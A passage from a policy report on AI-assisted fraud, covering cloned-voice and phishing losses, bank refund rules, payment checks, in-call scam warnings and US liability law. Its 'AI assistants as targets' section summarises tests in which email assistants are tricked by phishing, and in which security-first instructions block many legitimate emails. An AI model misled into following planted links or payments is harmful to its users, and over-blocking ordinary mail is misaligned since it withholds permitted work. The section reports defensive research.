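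Survey respondents are no better than complainants at knowing whether criminals used AI, and a direct question about AI may prompt more of them to say yes. Because the survey's estimate covers a whole country, a few respondents who misremember a scam can also add hundreds of thousands of victims to it. Still, only a very large error would explain the entire difference.

The $129 million indictment is another reason to think that the FBI's count is too low. Spread evenly over the 20 months of the alleged scheme, the losses come to about $77 million a year, two and a half times the $30.3 million in AI-related losses that the FBI recorded for all business email compromise in 2025. Some victims were outside the United States, and more of the thefts may have happened in 2024 than in 2025. But the five American companies that prosecutors list lost a total of $20.4 million, about two-thirds of the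 FBI's figure, and one gang is unlikely to have committed most of the AI-assisted fraud in the country.

Some of these companies may have complained without mentioning AI, or gone directly to an FBI field office. The FBI acknowledges that its ransomware figures leave out companies that report to field offices, and its payment fraud figures probably do too.

### Famous cases and typical losses

News coverage has a different bias, because it favors large losses and unusual methods. Arup lost about 200 times as much as the average company that complained to the FBI about business email compromise. A $123,000 loss to an ordinary false invoice rarely makes the news, while a video call full of synthetic colleagues is remarkable however much was lost. The famous cases alone therefore make AI impersonation seem a much larger part of fraud than the complaints suggest.

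Even less is known about failed attempts. The New York firm's narrow escape became public only because prosecutors included it in an indictment. Without a record of failed attempts, nobody can calculate how often a trained employee, a suspicious colleague or a payment rule stops a fraud. The $129 million case is an unusually good one to study because it involved thousands of companies and a single gang. Investigators could ask a sample of the companies that did not pay what happened, and learn which defences worked.

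### Cloned voices and ordinary deception

How far the true share of AI-assisted fraud could differ from the FBI's figure depends on two unknowns:

true AI share = recorded share × *v* ÷ *d*

Here *v* is the proportion of recorded AI-related losses in which criminals really used AI, and *d* is the proportion of losses to AI-assisted fraud that the FBI records as AI-related. The formula assumes that victims are equally likely to report fraud whether or not it involved AI. The recorded shares in the table come from the FBI, but the values of *v* and *d* are invented.

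| Assumption | Business email compromise | Investment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded share is right (*v* = 1, *d* = 1) | 1% | 7% |
| Half of the recorded losses did not involve AI (*v* = 0.5, *d* = 1) | 0.5% | 4% |
| The FBI's label misses half of the AI-assisted losses (*v* = 1, *d* = 0.5) | 2% | 15% |
| The label misses nine-tenths (*v* = 1, *d* = 0.1) | 10% | 73% |
| Both kinds of error are large (*v* = 0.5, *d* = 0.1) | 5% | 37% |

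The range for investment fraud is too wide to be useful. AI could play a part in a small minority of these losses or in most of them, and complaints alone are not enough to determine which.

Business email compromise is less uncertain, at least for cloned voices. An employee who pays because she recognises her director's voice usually finds out later that the director never called, which gives her an obvious reason to suspect a clone and say so in a complaint. If she pays because of an AI-written email and later learns that the director did not send it, she still can't tell who or what wrote it. So *d* is probably much higher for voices than for text.

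Adding a full year of the alleged $129 million scheme to the FBI's count would raise the AI-related share of business email compromise losses to about 3.5%. This rough figure includes foreign victims and may count some losses twice, but it leaves out other gangs whose victims did not mention AI. It suggests that cloned voices played a part in a few per cent of these losses in 2025. If they had played a part in half, the FBI would have missed about 98% of the losses involving them, which seems unlikely because victims have a clear reason to mention a cloned voice.

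A perfect block on voice cloning would therefore have affected only a small part of the $3 billion that companies reported losing to business email compromise in 2025. Companies would have saved even less, because some gangs would have gone back to email or used a human mimic. Checks on the payment itself could apply to all $3 billion, whether a person or a machine made the request.

The share may already be higher, because cloning has become cheap and the FBI's figures end in December 2025, before most of the cases described here became public. The FBI's next report will allow the first comparison between years. It would be far more useful if the FBI asked victims on its complaint form whether they had heard a voice they recognised, whether they had a recording, and whether they had tried to reach the real person before paying.

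## Safeguards in payments, phone networks and devices

Some safeguards can stop an impersonator even if the victim believes the call and no AI company has tried to prevent the fraud. For example, a company can require a second employee to approve a payment, or a bank can hold it. The best-documented case is Britain, where banks must refund most victims of payment scams. Losses from domestic scams there fell by about a fifth in the first year of the rule, although some fraud may have moved to payments the rule does not cover.

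### Call-backs, second approvers and code words

A call-back check works because attackers control the call they made but not the real person's phone. It fails if Ruth, the invoice clerk in the earlier example, rings a number the caller gave her instead of the one she already has for Martin, her director. It also fails if she accepts a substitute, such as a video call like the one that reassured the worker at Arup.

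With two-person approval, the payment system does not release money until a second employee agrees. This adds no protection if Ruth's colleague approves whatever she sends. The colleague has to check the request independently, as the operations department in the New York case may have done.

A family code word is a secret that a caller must give before anyone sends money. A scammer can copy a daughter's voice from her videos without learning the word. But a frightened daughter might forget it, so a wrong answer does not prove that the caller is an impostor.

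Nobody appears to have run a trial measuring how often any of these checks stops fraud. The argument for them is based on how they work and on a few documented cases.

### Keeping to a procedure under pressure

Training people to follow a fixed procedure stays useful as fakes improve, because people take the same steps every time someone asks them to pay a new account, whether or not they suspect a fake. The procedure also makes the conversation easier, since Ruth can tell "Martin" that company rules require her to call back, without accusing him of being an impostor.

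A caller can talk someone out of following a procedure. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, but the ViKing experiment with AI callers suggests that it is common. In that experiment, 38% of the participants who had just heard a detailed rule against giving away sensitive information still did so, though they were only playing a role.

The other source is the one-time passcode, a short number that a bank sends to confirm a card payment. Banks tell customers to keep these codes secret, but the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, describes criminals persuading customers to reveal them. Fraud using stolen card details for remote purchases reached 3.2 million cases in 2025, 13% more than the year before, though the report gives no figure for how many involved a passcode. The average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016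 to £132, and UK Finance partly credits the codes and related checks, so passcodes may still limit losses even though some customers are persuaded to reveal them.

Employers can build the procedure into the payment software so that it doesn't depend on Ruth's resolve. If the software blocks payments to new accounts without a second approval, a caller who persuades her to skip the check still can't get the money. Martin also has to accept being called back, even when he is in a hurry, or his staff will learn to make exceptions for him.

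### Passkeys and verified phone numbers

A passkey replaces a password with two linked cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, and the user's device or password manager holds the private key. When the user signs in, the website sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature. The browser offers each passkey only to the website it belongs to, so a lookalike site gets nothing it can use. The user also has no code to read out to a caller.

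Ruth could therefore believe a fake login page is real and still not give away her account. Criminals can try to get round the passkey, for example by persuading a help desk to reset her access. Passkeys also don't stop her from signing in to the real bank and paying the wrong person.

Phone networks can check the number a call appears to come from. Without this check, criminals can often display someone else's number, which is called spoofing. Under the American system, STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company attaches a signed statement of how confident it is that the caller is allowed to use the number. The recipient's company checks the signature and can label or block a suspicious call. Older network equipment may drop the signature before the call reaches the recipient's company.

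This check verifies the number a call comes from, but not who is calling. The SIM boxes that Europol describes use real SIM cards, so their calls can have genuine numbers. The check would not have helped Deborah Del Mastro, the California mother in the false kidnapping, because she answered a call from an unknown number. It is most useful when the number is part of the deception, as when Ruth's phone shows Martin's name.

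Phone scams are expensive enough to justify better checks. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance figures showing that, in the first half of 2026, 16% of scams involving payments that victims authorised started on phone networks, but these accounted for 33% of the losses. That works out at about £4,700 per case, compared with £1,300 for scams that started online.

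### Payment delays and payee-name checks

A payee-name check compares the name the payer types with the name on the receiving account. If Ruth thinks she is paying a furniture supplier but the account belongs to a stranger, her bank warns her before the money leaves. But the attackers can prepare her for the warning, perhaps by saying the supplier uses an agent's account.

The check cannot help when the victim knows the real name on the account and trusts its owner. UK Finance therefore separates scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else from scams in which the victim pays the intended recipient, who is a criminal.

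| Type of scam | Losses in 2025 | Compared with earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a bank or the police | £55.5 million | Lowest since 2020 |
| False invoices and changed account details | £41.3 million | Lowest since 2020 |
| Other impersonation | £36.9 million | Lowest since 2020 |
| Impersonating a chief executive | £5.6 million | Lowest since 2021 |
| Investment | £221.5 million | Highest recorded |
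| Purchase of goods or services | £118.1 million | Highest recorded |
| Advance fee | £58.4 million | Highest recorded |
| Romance | £39.2 million | Highest recorded |

The top four rows show redirected payments, including the frauds in which a cloned voice would help most. Redirected payments fell from over half of losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025, while voice cloning became cheap and easy. Cloning may have kept these losses higher than they would otherwise have been, but it has not caused a surge in them.

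UK Finance suggests that name checks and payment warnings work better against redirected payments than against investment scams. This is plausible, but criminals may also have switched to investment scams because those pay more. In an earlier report on the first half of 2025, UK Finance (2025) partly credited education campaigns for the fall in impersonation scams. That would support training, but national totals cannot show how much of the fall came from the campaigns and how much from the banks' controls.

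A bank can also hold an unusual payment while its staff speak to the customer. The delay removes the urgency that scammers depend on, and staff can try to persuade the customer to reconsider, which some banks call "breaking the spell". Holding the payment matters because banks rarely recover money once it is sent. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study of the British refund rule, found that the victims' banks recovered only 16% of the money in refundable claims.

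### When banks have to refund victims

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund customers whom criminals trick into making a domestic bank transfer. The industry calls this authorised push payment fraud. The victim's bank normally has to refund up to £85,000 within five working days, and can deduct up to £100. The bank that received the money covers half the cost. Banks can refuse customers who were not careful enough, unless a vulnerability made them less able to protect themselves. Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that no other country requires such refunds.

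The rule gives banks a financial reason to prevent fraud. Suppose a bank could spend £1 million on controls that would prevent £3 million of scam losses. If its customers bear the losses, the controls leave the bank £1 million worse off. If it has to refund half, the controls save it £1.5 million in refunds and leave it £500,000 better off. Making the receiving bank pay the other half gives it a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money.

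Many large banks already gave refunds under a voluntary code, so the rule affected other firms most. In 2023, members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, compared with 17% for non-members. One non-member told Frontier that the rule led its chief executive to review its defences. The firm then added new detection models, holds on risky payments and clearer name-check messages, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

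Frontier, which the regulator hired to evaluate the rule, found that the value of scams in the rule's first year was about 21% lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. Every bank came under the rule at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier instead points out that the firms with the highest fraud rates improved the most. For the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments, that rate fell by 52% to 94%, while for the five that had received the least, it fell by at most 23%. This supports the idea that the rule worked, but unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own.

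Some of the fraud may have moved to international transfers, which the rule does not cover. Losses from scams involving those transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier puts the banks' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, so the £73 million reduction leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole international increase, and also reduced scams that victims had not yet reported, the net result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier thinks fraud would have grown without the rule, which would make the true benefit larger.

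The banks dispute that the rule is stopping fraud. UK Finance (2026) points out that losses from authorised payments rose by 19% in 2025. UK Finance counts scams when a bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts them when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 probably concerned payments made before the rule. Because of this delay, Frontier also cannot yet tell whether investment scams have fallen since the rule began.

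The newest figures strengthen the banks' argument. According to Business Quarter, losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, and cases rose 25%. Late reporting probably explains little of the rise in cases, since about 69% were purchase scams, which victims usually notice quickly. However, UK Finance's totals include business and international payments. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which counts only domestic claims from consumers, very small businesses and small charities, describes claim numbers as steady up to March 2026.

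Victims are certainly getting more of their money back, although the published refund rates differ because they cover different losses:

| Refund rate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 88% | Scams the rule covers, October 2024 to March 2026 (regulator) |
| 65%, up from 54% before the rule | Domestic transfer scams, including some the rule does not cover (Frontier) |
| 65% | All authorised payment scams, first half of 2026 (UK Finance) |

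The Payment Systems Regulator also quotes the evaluation's figure of 97% for claims the rule covers. The regulator's own figure of 88% is lower partly because it includes losses above the £85,000 limit and the first £100, which banks may deduct.

Refunds do not seem to have made people careless, though some critics had predicted they would. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. This is weak evidence, partly because banks told Frontier that this ground for refusal is hard to use. A January 2025 survey also found that only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule, so most had no reason to become less careful because of it.

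The rule would probably not help Ruth's employer, because it excludes all but the smallest businesses. *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, says that the regulator also set the limit well below the £415,000 first planned, after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. Even so, more than 99% of refundable claims fall below the limit. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) planned a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026.

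Banks also object that they pay for fraud that starts on other companies' services. UK Finance wants online platforms and phone companies to do more to prevent it, and possibly to help pay for prevention. Banks would benefit from sharing the cost, but the British experience suggests that companies act when fraud costs them money.

### Warnings during a call

Phone software can also check calls for signs of a scam. It transcribes the conversation, and a language model searches the text for patterns such as a false accusation followed by questions about savings. The model assesses the caller's intent, so it does not need to determine whether the voice is synthetic. Running a small model on the phone itself can keep the conversation private.

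*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained such models on 571 Korean phone scams in which callers posed as prosecutors. The models assess whether a conversation is a scam and predict what the caller will say next. A correct prediction gives the user a reason to believe the warning.

To test the warnings, the researchers played a scripted scam call to 98 people, who knew the caller might be a real prosecutor or a fraudster. One group received no alerts, another received one alert when the caller asked for financial information, and the third received predictions throughout the call. The table shows how suspicious each group felt, with higher scores meaning more suspicion.

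| Stage of the call | No alert | One alert | Predictions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller describes a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| The caller says the person is involved | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| The caller sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| The caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| The caller issues a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that a single alert has only a temporary effect, because the group that received one did not differ significantly from the group without alerts over the whole call. But the alert came at the fourth stage, so it could not have affected the first three. At the last stage, the single-alert group was almost as suspicious as the group with predictions, and much more suspicious than the group without alerts. The experiment suggests that one well-timed alert may work about as well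 as constant help.

The evidence that alerts work is modest. The groups differed significantly only at the last two stages, and neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for testing five stages. The study also measured suspicion, not whether people hung up or refused to pay, and a suspicious person may still pay, as the worker at Arup did.

False alarms could make people ignore the warnings. The best model was right about 98% of the time and wrongly flagged about 2% of the genuine conversations. At that rate, someone who received ten genuine calls a day would get a false alarm about every five days. The true rate could be lower, because all the genuine examples were police officers issuing a summons, and those calls sound much more like this scam than a chat with a friend would. Three commercial models without the special training wrongly flagged nearly half of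 the same genuine examples.

Scammers can also prepare victims for a warning. Kim and colleagues give the example of a caller who answers a "fake prosecutor" alert with forged court documents. Some people distrust warnings anyway. The Paypers reports that in a survey commissioned by a fraud-prevention company, 30% of British adults suspected that banks' warnings were mainly a way to shift responsibility onto customers. That company has a reason to publicise the weaknesses of existing warnings, but the suspicion is understandable when a bank can refuse to refund a customer who was not careful enough.

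### AI assistants as targets

An AI assistant that reads someone's messages also has to decide which ones to trust. The test of assistants by He and colleagues, described earlier, showed that a safety instruction can greatly reduce how often impersonators succeed. Litvak (2026) found in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* that the instructions a company gives an email assistant can matter as much as the choice of model.

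Litvak tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, giving each one ten different sets of instructions. The models judged 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, and decided whether to follow the links. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, missed under 1% of the phishing emails with one set of instructions and 97% with another.

The instructions that made models most cautious were impractical. On average, models told to put security first missed only 7% of the phishing emails but blocked 57% of the legitimate ones. Models told to work efficiently missed 55% of the phishing emails and still blocked 26% of the legitimate ones. A company could easily choose the efficiency instruction because it sounds like what customers want from an assistant.

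More specific instructions worked better at first. When Litvak instructed the models to focus on one reliable warning sign, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But it caught only about 30% of a small set of phishing emails that lacked the sign, and it blocked 72% of a separate set of legitimate emails that had it. Some of the stronger models got worse with these instructions because they stopped using other evidence.

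Employees who learn to look for bad grammar have the same problem when a scam is well written. Litvak argues that an assistant needs information that the attacker does not control, such as a database of known threats. This serves the same purpose as Ruth's call to Martin.

A payment app could also limit what a deceived assistant can do, for example by requiring the user to approve every payment to a new recipient. The approval screen should show the account name from the bank rather than the assistant's description of the payment, because a deceived assistant will probably describe the payment as genuine.

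## How much of the burden model developers can carry

Companies that clone voices can carry more of the burden than companies that build text models. A voice service can check whether the voice's owner has consented, with little inconvenience to honest users, while the developer of a text model often can't tell what a message is for. But criminals can also download cloning programs whose fake voices are about as hard to detect as those from commercial services, so restrictions on companies mainly stop people with little skill or patience. American law in late 2026 punishes the impersonator and requires almost nothing specific of the company whose tool the impersonator used.

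### The argument for holding developers responsible

Employers have to train each employee and repeat the training as they forget it. A safeguard in a voice-cloning service protects everyone its users might target, including people who don't know that voices can be cloned. A developer can also see that one account has requested 40 versions of the same plea for money, while each victim sees only one. Relatively few companies would have to add safeguards, and they profit from the tools.

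In comments supporting an FTC proposal, Consumer Reports argued that companies should have to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm their products could cause. It compared this duty to data security, where, it wrote, the FTC had held for nineteen years that companies must protect consumers from malicious outsiders, even though the outsiders commit the crime.

American law already expects companies to guard against other people's crimes, as when it requires hospitals to secure patient records. That security protects patients because a thief has to get the records from someone who holds them. But safeguards in one voice-cloning program offer less protection, because a criminal who wants to copy a finance director's voice can use another program.

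Consumer Reports also collected stories from its members, and two of them suggest awareness is not enough. A member with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work fell for a caller who sounded like a nephew. Another member told a caller that they had heard of such scams, but was almost convinced when the caller put "Nate" on the line. Nobody seems to have checked whether these voices were synthetic, and such stories can't show how often alert people are fooled.

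Heiding and Lermen, who tested how readily AI models write scam emails, go further than Consumer Reports. They suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to monitor for misuse and making them liable for losses that result from inadequate safeguards. Companies now do this work voluntarily and unevenly, and liability would give those that do it poorly a reason to catch up. Heiding and Lermen don't expect developers to solve the whole problem, and they also want cryptographic proof of who sent a message and identity checks on people who register web addresses.

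A liability rule needs a definition of "inadequate". A voice service could meet a fairly clear standard, such as the live consent check described earlier. A single request to a text model is harder to judge, so a court could more fairly ask whether the developer looked for suspicious patterns across an account's requests.

Some proposals would cost far more than a consent check. Consumer Reports also suggested that companies supervise voice cloning instead of letting customers do it alone, according to *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds*. Five minutes of supervision by an employee earning $20 an hour would cost about $1.70 per clone, a third of the $5 that ElevenLabs charged in 2025. That might be reasonable for a professional service, but it would probably end free cloning.

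### Whether criminals can do without commercial services

Open-weight cloning models are easy to find. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (Arata and Kurihara, 2026) describes one that copies a voice from a short recording. Its four billion parameters take up about eight gigabytes at the usual precision, which a good gaming computer can hold. The report compares it with three other downloadable cloning models, F5-TTS, XTTS v2 and CosyVoice 2.

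Software scored each clone on how closely it matched the real speaker. The new model beat XTTS v2 in Japanese, 0.677 to 0.622. In Korean, which was missing from its training recordings, it effectively tied XTTS v2, 0.747 to 0.741. F5-TTS copied Chinese voices most closely but often garbled the words. A criminal can therefore try several models and keep the one that works best in the victim's language.

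Arata and Kurihara did not test any commercial service, but the listening experiments described earlier allow a rough comparison. The table shows d′, a measure of how well people can tell clones from real voices, where 0 means they can't.

| Clones | d′ |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Barrington and colleagues | 0.73 |
| Open-source program, no extra training on the speaker, Yang and colleagues | 0.51 |
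| Open-source program, extra training on the speaker, Yang and colleagues | 0.27 |
| ElevenLabs, Lavan and colleagues' first test | 0.10 |

The results for the open-source clones fall between the two commercial results. The experiments used different languages and recordings, so they can't show which program is best, but they don't suggest that a criminal would lose much by avoiding ElevenLabs. Müller and Choong's players found fakes from commercial services harder to catch than the average fake, but that average includes older and weaker systems that a criminal would have no reason to choose.

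For text, downloadable models also seem to be good enough substitutes. In Heiding and Lermen's experiment with older volunteers, emails written by downloadable models from Meta and DeepSeek drew clicks at least as often as emails written by Grok, Claude and GPT, though too few people clicked to rank the models.

Criminals already use such models for hacking. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency says attackers combine widely available hacking programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to commercial models.

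The NCSC was describing attacks on computer networks, not fraud, and Martin's article does not give the share of attackers who used each route. Still, breaking into a network is usually harder for a model than writing a short phone script, so if open-weight models are good enough for network attacks, they can probably write the scripts too.

The trade in resold access is more encouraging for developers. Some criminals evidently pay for commercial models even though they could download others for free, so the free ones must be less capable or less convenient. Resold access also still runs through the developer's systems, so the developer can look for accounts that serve many unrelated users and close them. It has no such control over a downloaded model.

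### Which criminals restrictions still stop

Running a cloning model at home takes a suitable computer, some technical skill and time, especially if the voice has to respond during a live call. Someone who wants to trick a relative and finds that the usual website requires consent may give up. But the gang accused of stealing $129 million had months to prepare and millions of dollars to gain, so it could easily have hired someone to set up the software.

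The next table uses invented numbers to show how this difference matters. In this example, every commercial service adds a check, and together the checks block 80% of attempts.

| | Opportunists | Organised gangs | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Share of losses | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Blocked attackers who find an equally good substitute | 30% | 95% | |
| Fall in attempts | 56% | 4% | 40% |
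| Fall in losses | 56% | 4% | 14% |

In this example, restricting models prevents 40% of the attempts but only 14% of the losses. Restrictions would help families more than large companies if opportunists mostly call families. That is a guess, because nobody has measured how many criminals of either kind give up after a model refuses to help.

The benefit of restricting models could also shrink with time. One skilled person can turn an open-weight model into a simple website and sell access to people who couldn't have set it up themselves. Europol already describes a dark-web trade in unrestricted language models. Restrictions would work better if police also pursued the sellers.

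A check at only one company achieves much less than checks at every company, because fraudsters can most easily switch to another commercial service. This is the best reason to require checks by law instead of leaving them to each company. According to Claburn, Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports audit, acknowledged that open-source software complicates matters but still thought it worth pressing American companies to do better. Her argument is persuasive for a consent check that imposes little burden, but less so for measures that burden many honest users, since the small reduction in fraud might not justify them.

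### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. An American judge, Learned Hand, had put a similar idea into a formula for carelessness in 1947:

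*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the chance of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the harm. A party is careless if it skips a precaution when *B* is smaller than *P* × *L*. If the precaution only sometimes works, *P* should be how much it lowers the chance of harm.

Consent checks do well on this test. If a service makes a million clones a year and each honest user spends 30 seconds reading a sentence aloud, the users' time is worth $250,000 at $30 an hour. Deborah Del Mastro, the California mother in the false kidnapping, lost $5,400. Preventing 47 frauds of that size would make up for the users' time. If nine in ten blocked criminals found a substitute, the check would have to block about 460 clones, or one in every 2,200. The company would also have to pay for the software.

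A filter that refuses emotional requests for money usually costs more than it saves. In the earlier example, it stopped 900 scam requests and 49,950 honest ones. If each wrong refusal causes only $1 of trouble, the total is about $50,000. Suppose nine in ten of the blocked scammers get the message written elsewhere, and one in 100 of the remaining messages would have led to a payment. The filter then prevents about one fraud, which would have to be unusually large to outweigh the $50,000.

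The same reasoning applies outside AI companies. Suppose Ruth, the invoice clerk, pays 200 new accounts a year and spends five minutes calling back about each one. At $40 an hour, her calls cost about $670 a year. The average loss in business email compromise complaints to the FBI was $123,000. If call-backs stop 70% of these frauds, they are worth that cost for any firm with more than about a one in 130 chance of such a fraud each year.

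| Who could act | Cheap precaution | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a text model | Monitor accounts for repeated scam requests | Cannot see what people do with a downloaded model |
| Voice service | Check the speaker's consent | Cannot stop clones made elsewhere |
| Phone company | Verify numbers and block SIM boxes | Cannot tell who is really speaking |
| Bank | Hold unusual payments and check the payee's name | Usually does not hear the caller's story |
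| Employer | Require call-backs and a second approver | Does not protect employees' families at home |
| Victim | Call the real person | May be too frightened or rushed to do it |

Which party can prevent a fraud most cheaply depends on the fraud. Ruth's employer is well placed to stop a false invoice because it controls the payment and knows Martin's real number. A family has no finance department, so its bank is often the last organisation that could intervene. If the refund rule caused the whole fall in scams in Britain, it cost banks an extra 60p to 77p for each £1 of that fall.

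Leaving the whole loss with victims adds no new incentive to prevent fraud. People already have a strong reason to protect their savings, and they are still deceived, even though calling someone back takes almost no effort. Developers and phone companies usually bear none of the loss, so making them bear even a small share could change what they do.

### The difficulty of suing the right company

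A victim who sued a developer for a loss would first have to show which company's tool made the voice. None of the four fraud accounts described earlier identified the tool. The company could then argue that the criminal would otherwise have used an open-weight model, and the victim would struggle to disprove that.

A watermark could identify the company whose service generated the audio, but this gives companies a reason not to add one, because victims could more easily trace and sue them. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring every service to add watermarks, as Article 50 of the EU AI Act does, or by limiting the liability of companies that meet a set standard.

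A direct duty to check consent would be simpler to enforce. A regulator could test each service and fine those that failed, without waiting for a victim or tracing a recording. The Consumer Reports audit and the UCLA law students' tests of Speechify show that outsiders can test a service with an ordinary account.

Neither technical safeguards nor liability works well for open-weight models. Their developers can't recall copies already downloaded or add a check that users can't remove. A small research group also couldn't compensate a large gang's victims. Liability could discourage future releases, but existing models would remain available, and it would also affect researchers and people who need synthetic voices.

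### The FTC's impersonation rules

Since 2024, the FTC's Impersonation Rule has made it illegal to pose as a government body, a business or one of their officers. The FTC says violators may have to refund consumers and pay up to $53,088 per violation. The rule covers a caller who pretends to be a company's finance director but not one who pretends to be somebody's daughter, and it places no requirements on the company whose AI model generated the voice.

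The FTC has enforced the rule, but the redress it has secured is small compared with reported losses. Since the rule took effect, the agency has removed 19 websites that impersonated the FTC itself and secured over $80 million in redress for consumers, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026). People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025 alone (FTC, 2026), so the redress equals about 2% of one year's reported losses.

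In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending its impersonation rule to cover the impersonation of individuals. It also asked whether to ban companies, including AI platforms, from supplying goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, are being used for harmful impersonation. Legal Dive describes this as liability for the "means and instrumentalities" of fraud.

The phrase "reason to know" could matter a great deal, because a voice service rarely knows that a particular customer is a criminal but may have good reason to know that its consent check doesn't work. The Consumer Federation of America makes this argument in a complaint against Speechify, which Consumer Reports had audited more than a year earlier.

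The FTC has not adopted either extension. Consumer Reports asked it to restart work on impersonation of individuals (*More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*). In September 2026, the agency instead asked for comments on online platforms whose advertising systems may spread impersonation scams (Newsroom America, *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role*, 2026). New rules for platforms could reduce investment fraud that uses fake celebrity endorsements, but they would not cover a phone call to Ruth.

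The FTC can also act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The Consumer Federation of America says Speechify's weak checks meet this test, because the people whose voices are cloned may never have used the service, and better checks are affordable.

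That argument is strong for the person whose voice is copied, who can do little to prevent it. It is weaker for the person who pays, because Speechify could reply that a call-back would have avoided the loss. The complaint also calls the script-reading step deceptive, since it looks like a safeguard but accepts a recording of different words. Deception law can punish a company for a fake check, but that charge would not apply to a company that never claimed to check.

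The FTC may be reluctant to hold AI companies responsible for their customers' fraud. In 2024, it brought a case against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce detailed fake product reviews, and the company settled. In December 2025, the agency cancelled the settlement, partly because it considered the settlement an undue burden on AI innovation.

### Whether Section 230 protects voice services

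Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The Consumer Federation of America argues that the law doesn't protect Speechify, because the company's own model generates the speech. The federation cites a case against Roommates.com, a housing website that lost its protection partly because its menus made users state discriminatory preferences.

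Speechify could answer that the user writes the lie and chooses the voice, and that its software treats a scam script like any other text. A better comparison for the complaint is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which an appeals court let parents sue Snapchat's owner over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. The claim concerned the product's design rather than anything a user had published. A missing consent check is also a design choice, so a design claim seems the stronger route, but a court may not agree.

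### AI voices in robocalls

In February 2024, a week before the FTC finalised its Impersonation Rule, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced a ban on AI-cloned voices in robocalls, The Record reported. The FCC ruled that an older law on "artificial" voices covers AI-generated ones, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. The ruling applies to callers and places no requirements on the company that supplies the voice.

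The best-known penalty followed robocalls that imitated President Biden before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million (Gülen, 2025, *Consumer Reports: AI voice cloning tools have almost no security checks*), and the phone company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million. Both penalties were for the false caller number, and the calls took place before the FCC ruling that banned AI voices, so neither tested that ban.

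The case shows that regulators can act against phone companies as well as callers, but it did not prevent Biden's voice from being cloned again. In their 2026 tests, the UCLA students used Speechify to clone his voice from a speech and had the clone read the same message.

### Laws on voice likeness

In March 2025, Consumer Reports (2025) pointed out that no federal law specifically banned making an AI copy of someone's voice without consent. Several states have passed their own laws, and members of Congress have proposed a federal one.

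| Law | What it targets | What it means for a voice service |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Knowingly making someone's voice available to the public without authorisation | Also covers tools whose primary purpose is making unauthorised copies |
| Pennsylvania's digital forgery law | Creating and distributing a forged likeness, which can be a felony when used for fraud | No specific duty to check consent |
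| Washington's House Bill 1205 | Knowingly distributing a forged likeness in order to defraud, harass or threaten | Exempts "interactive computer services", though the Consumer Federation of America says this should not cover Speechify |
| NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025 | Unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or appearance | Would cover tools designed primarily to make such copies |

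The "primary purpose" test leaves a large gap. A company that also makes audiobooks, dubs films and restores lost voices can say fraud is not its main purpose, even if its consent check is useless. Laws that depend on knowledge or intent have a similar weakness, because a company that never asks about consent can claim it didn't know.

In July 2025, a federal judge in New York let two voice actors continue parts of their lawsuit against Lovo, one of the six voice services that Consumer Reports audited. The actors accused the company of selling copies of their voices without permission. Those sales are easier to connect to the company than a fraud by an unknown customer, because Lovo itself offered the voices for sale.

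The Consumer Federation of America has asked the attorneys general of Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Washington to investigate Speechify under their states' laws. In September 2026, it also published a coalition's letter asking Congress to hold companies accountable when their products facilitate fraud (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). None of the four laws in the table would explicitly require a service to run the cheap consent check that the evidence supports best.
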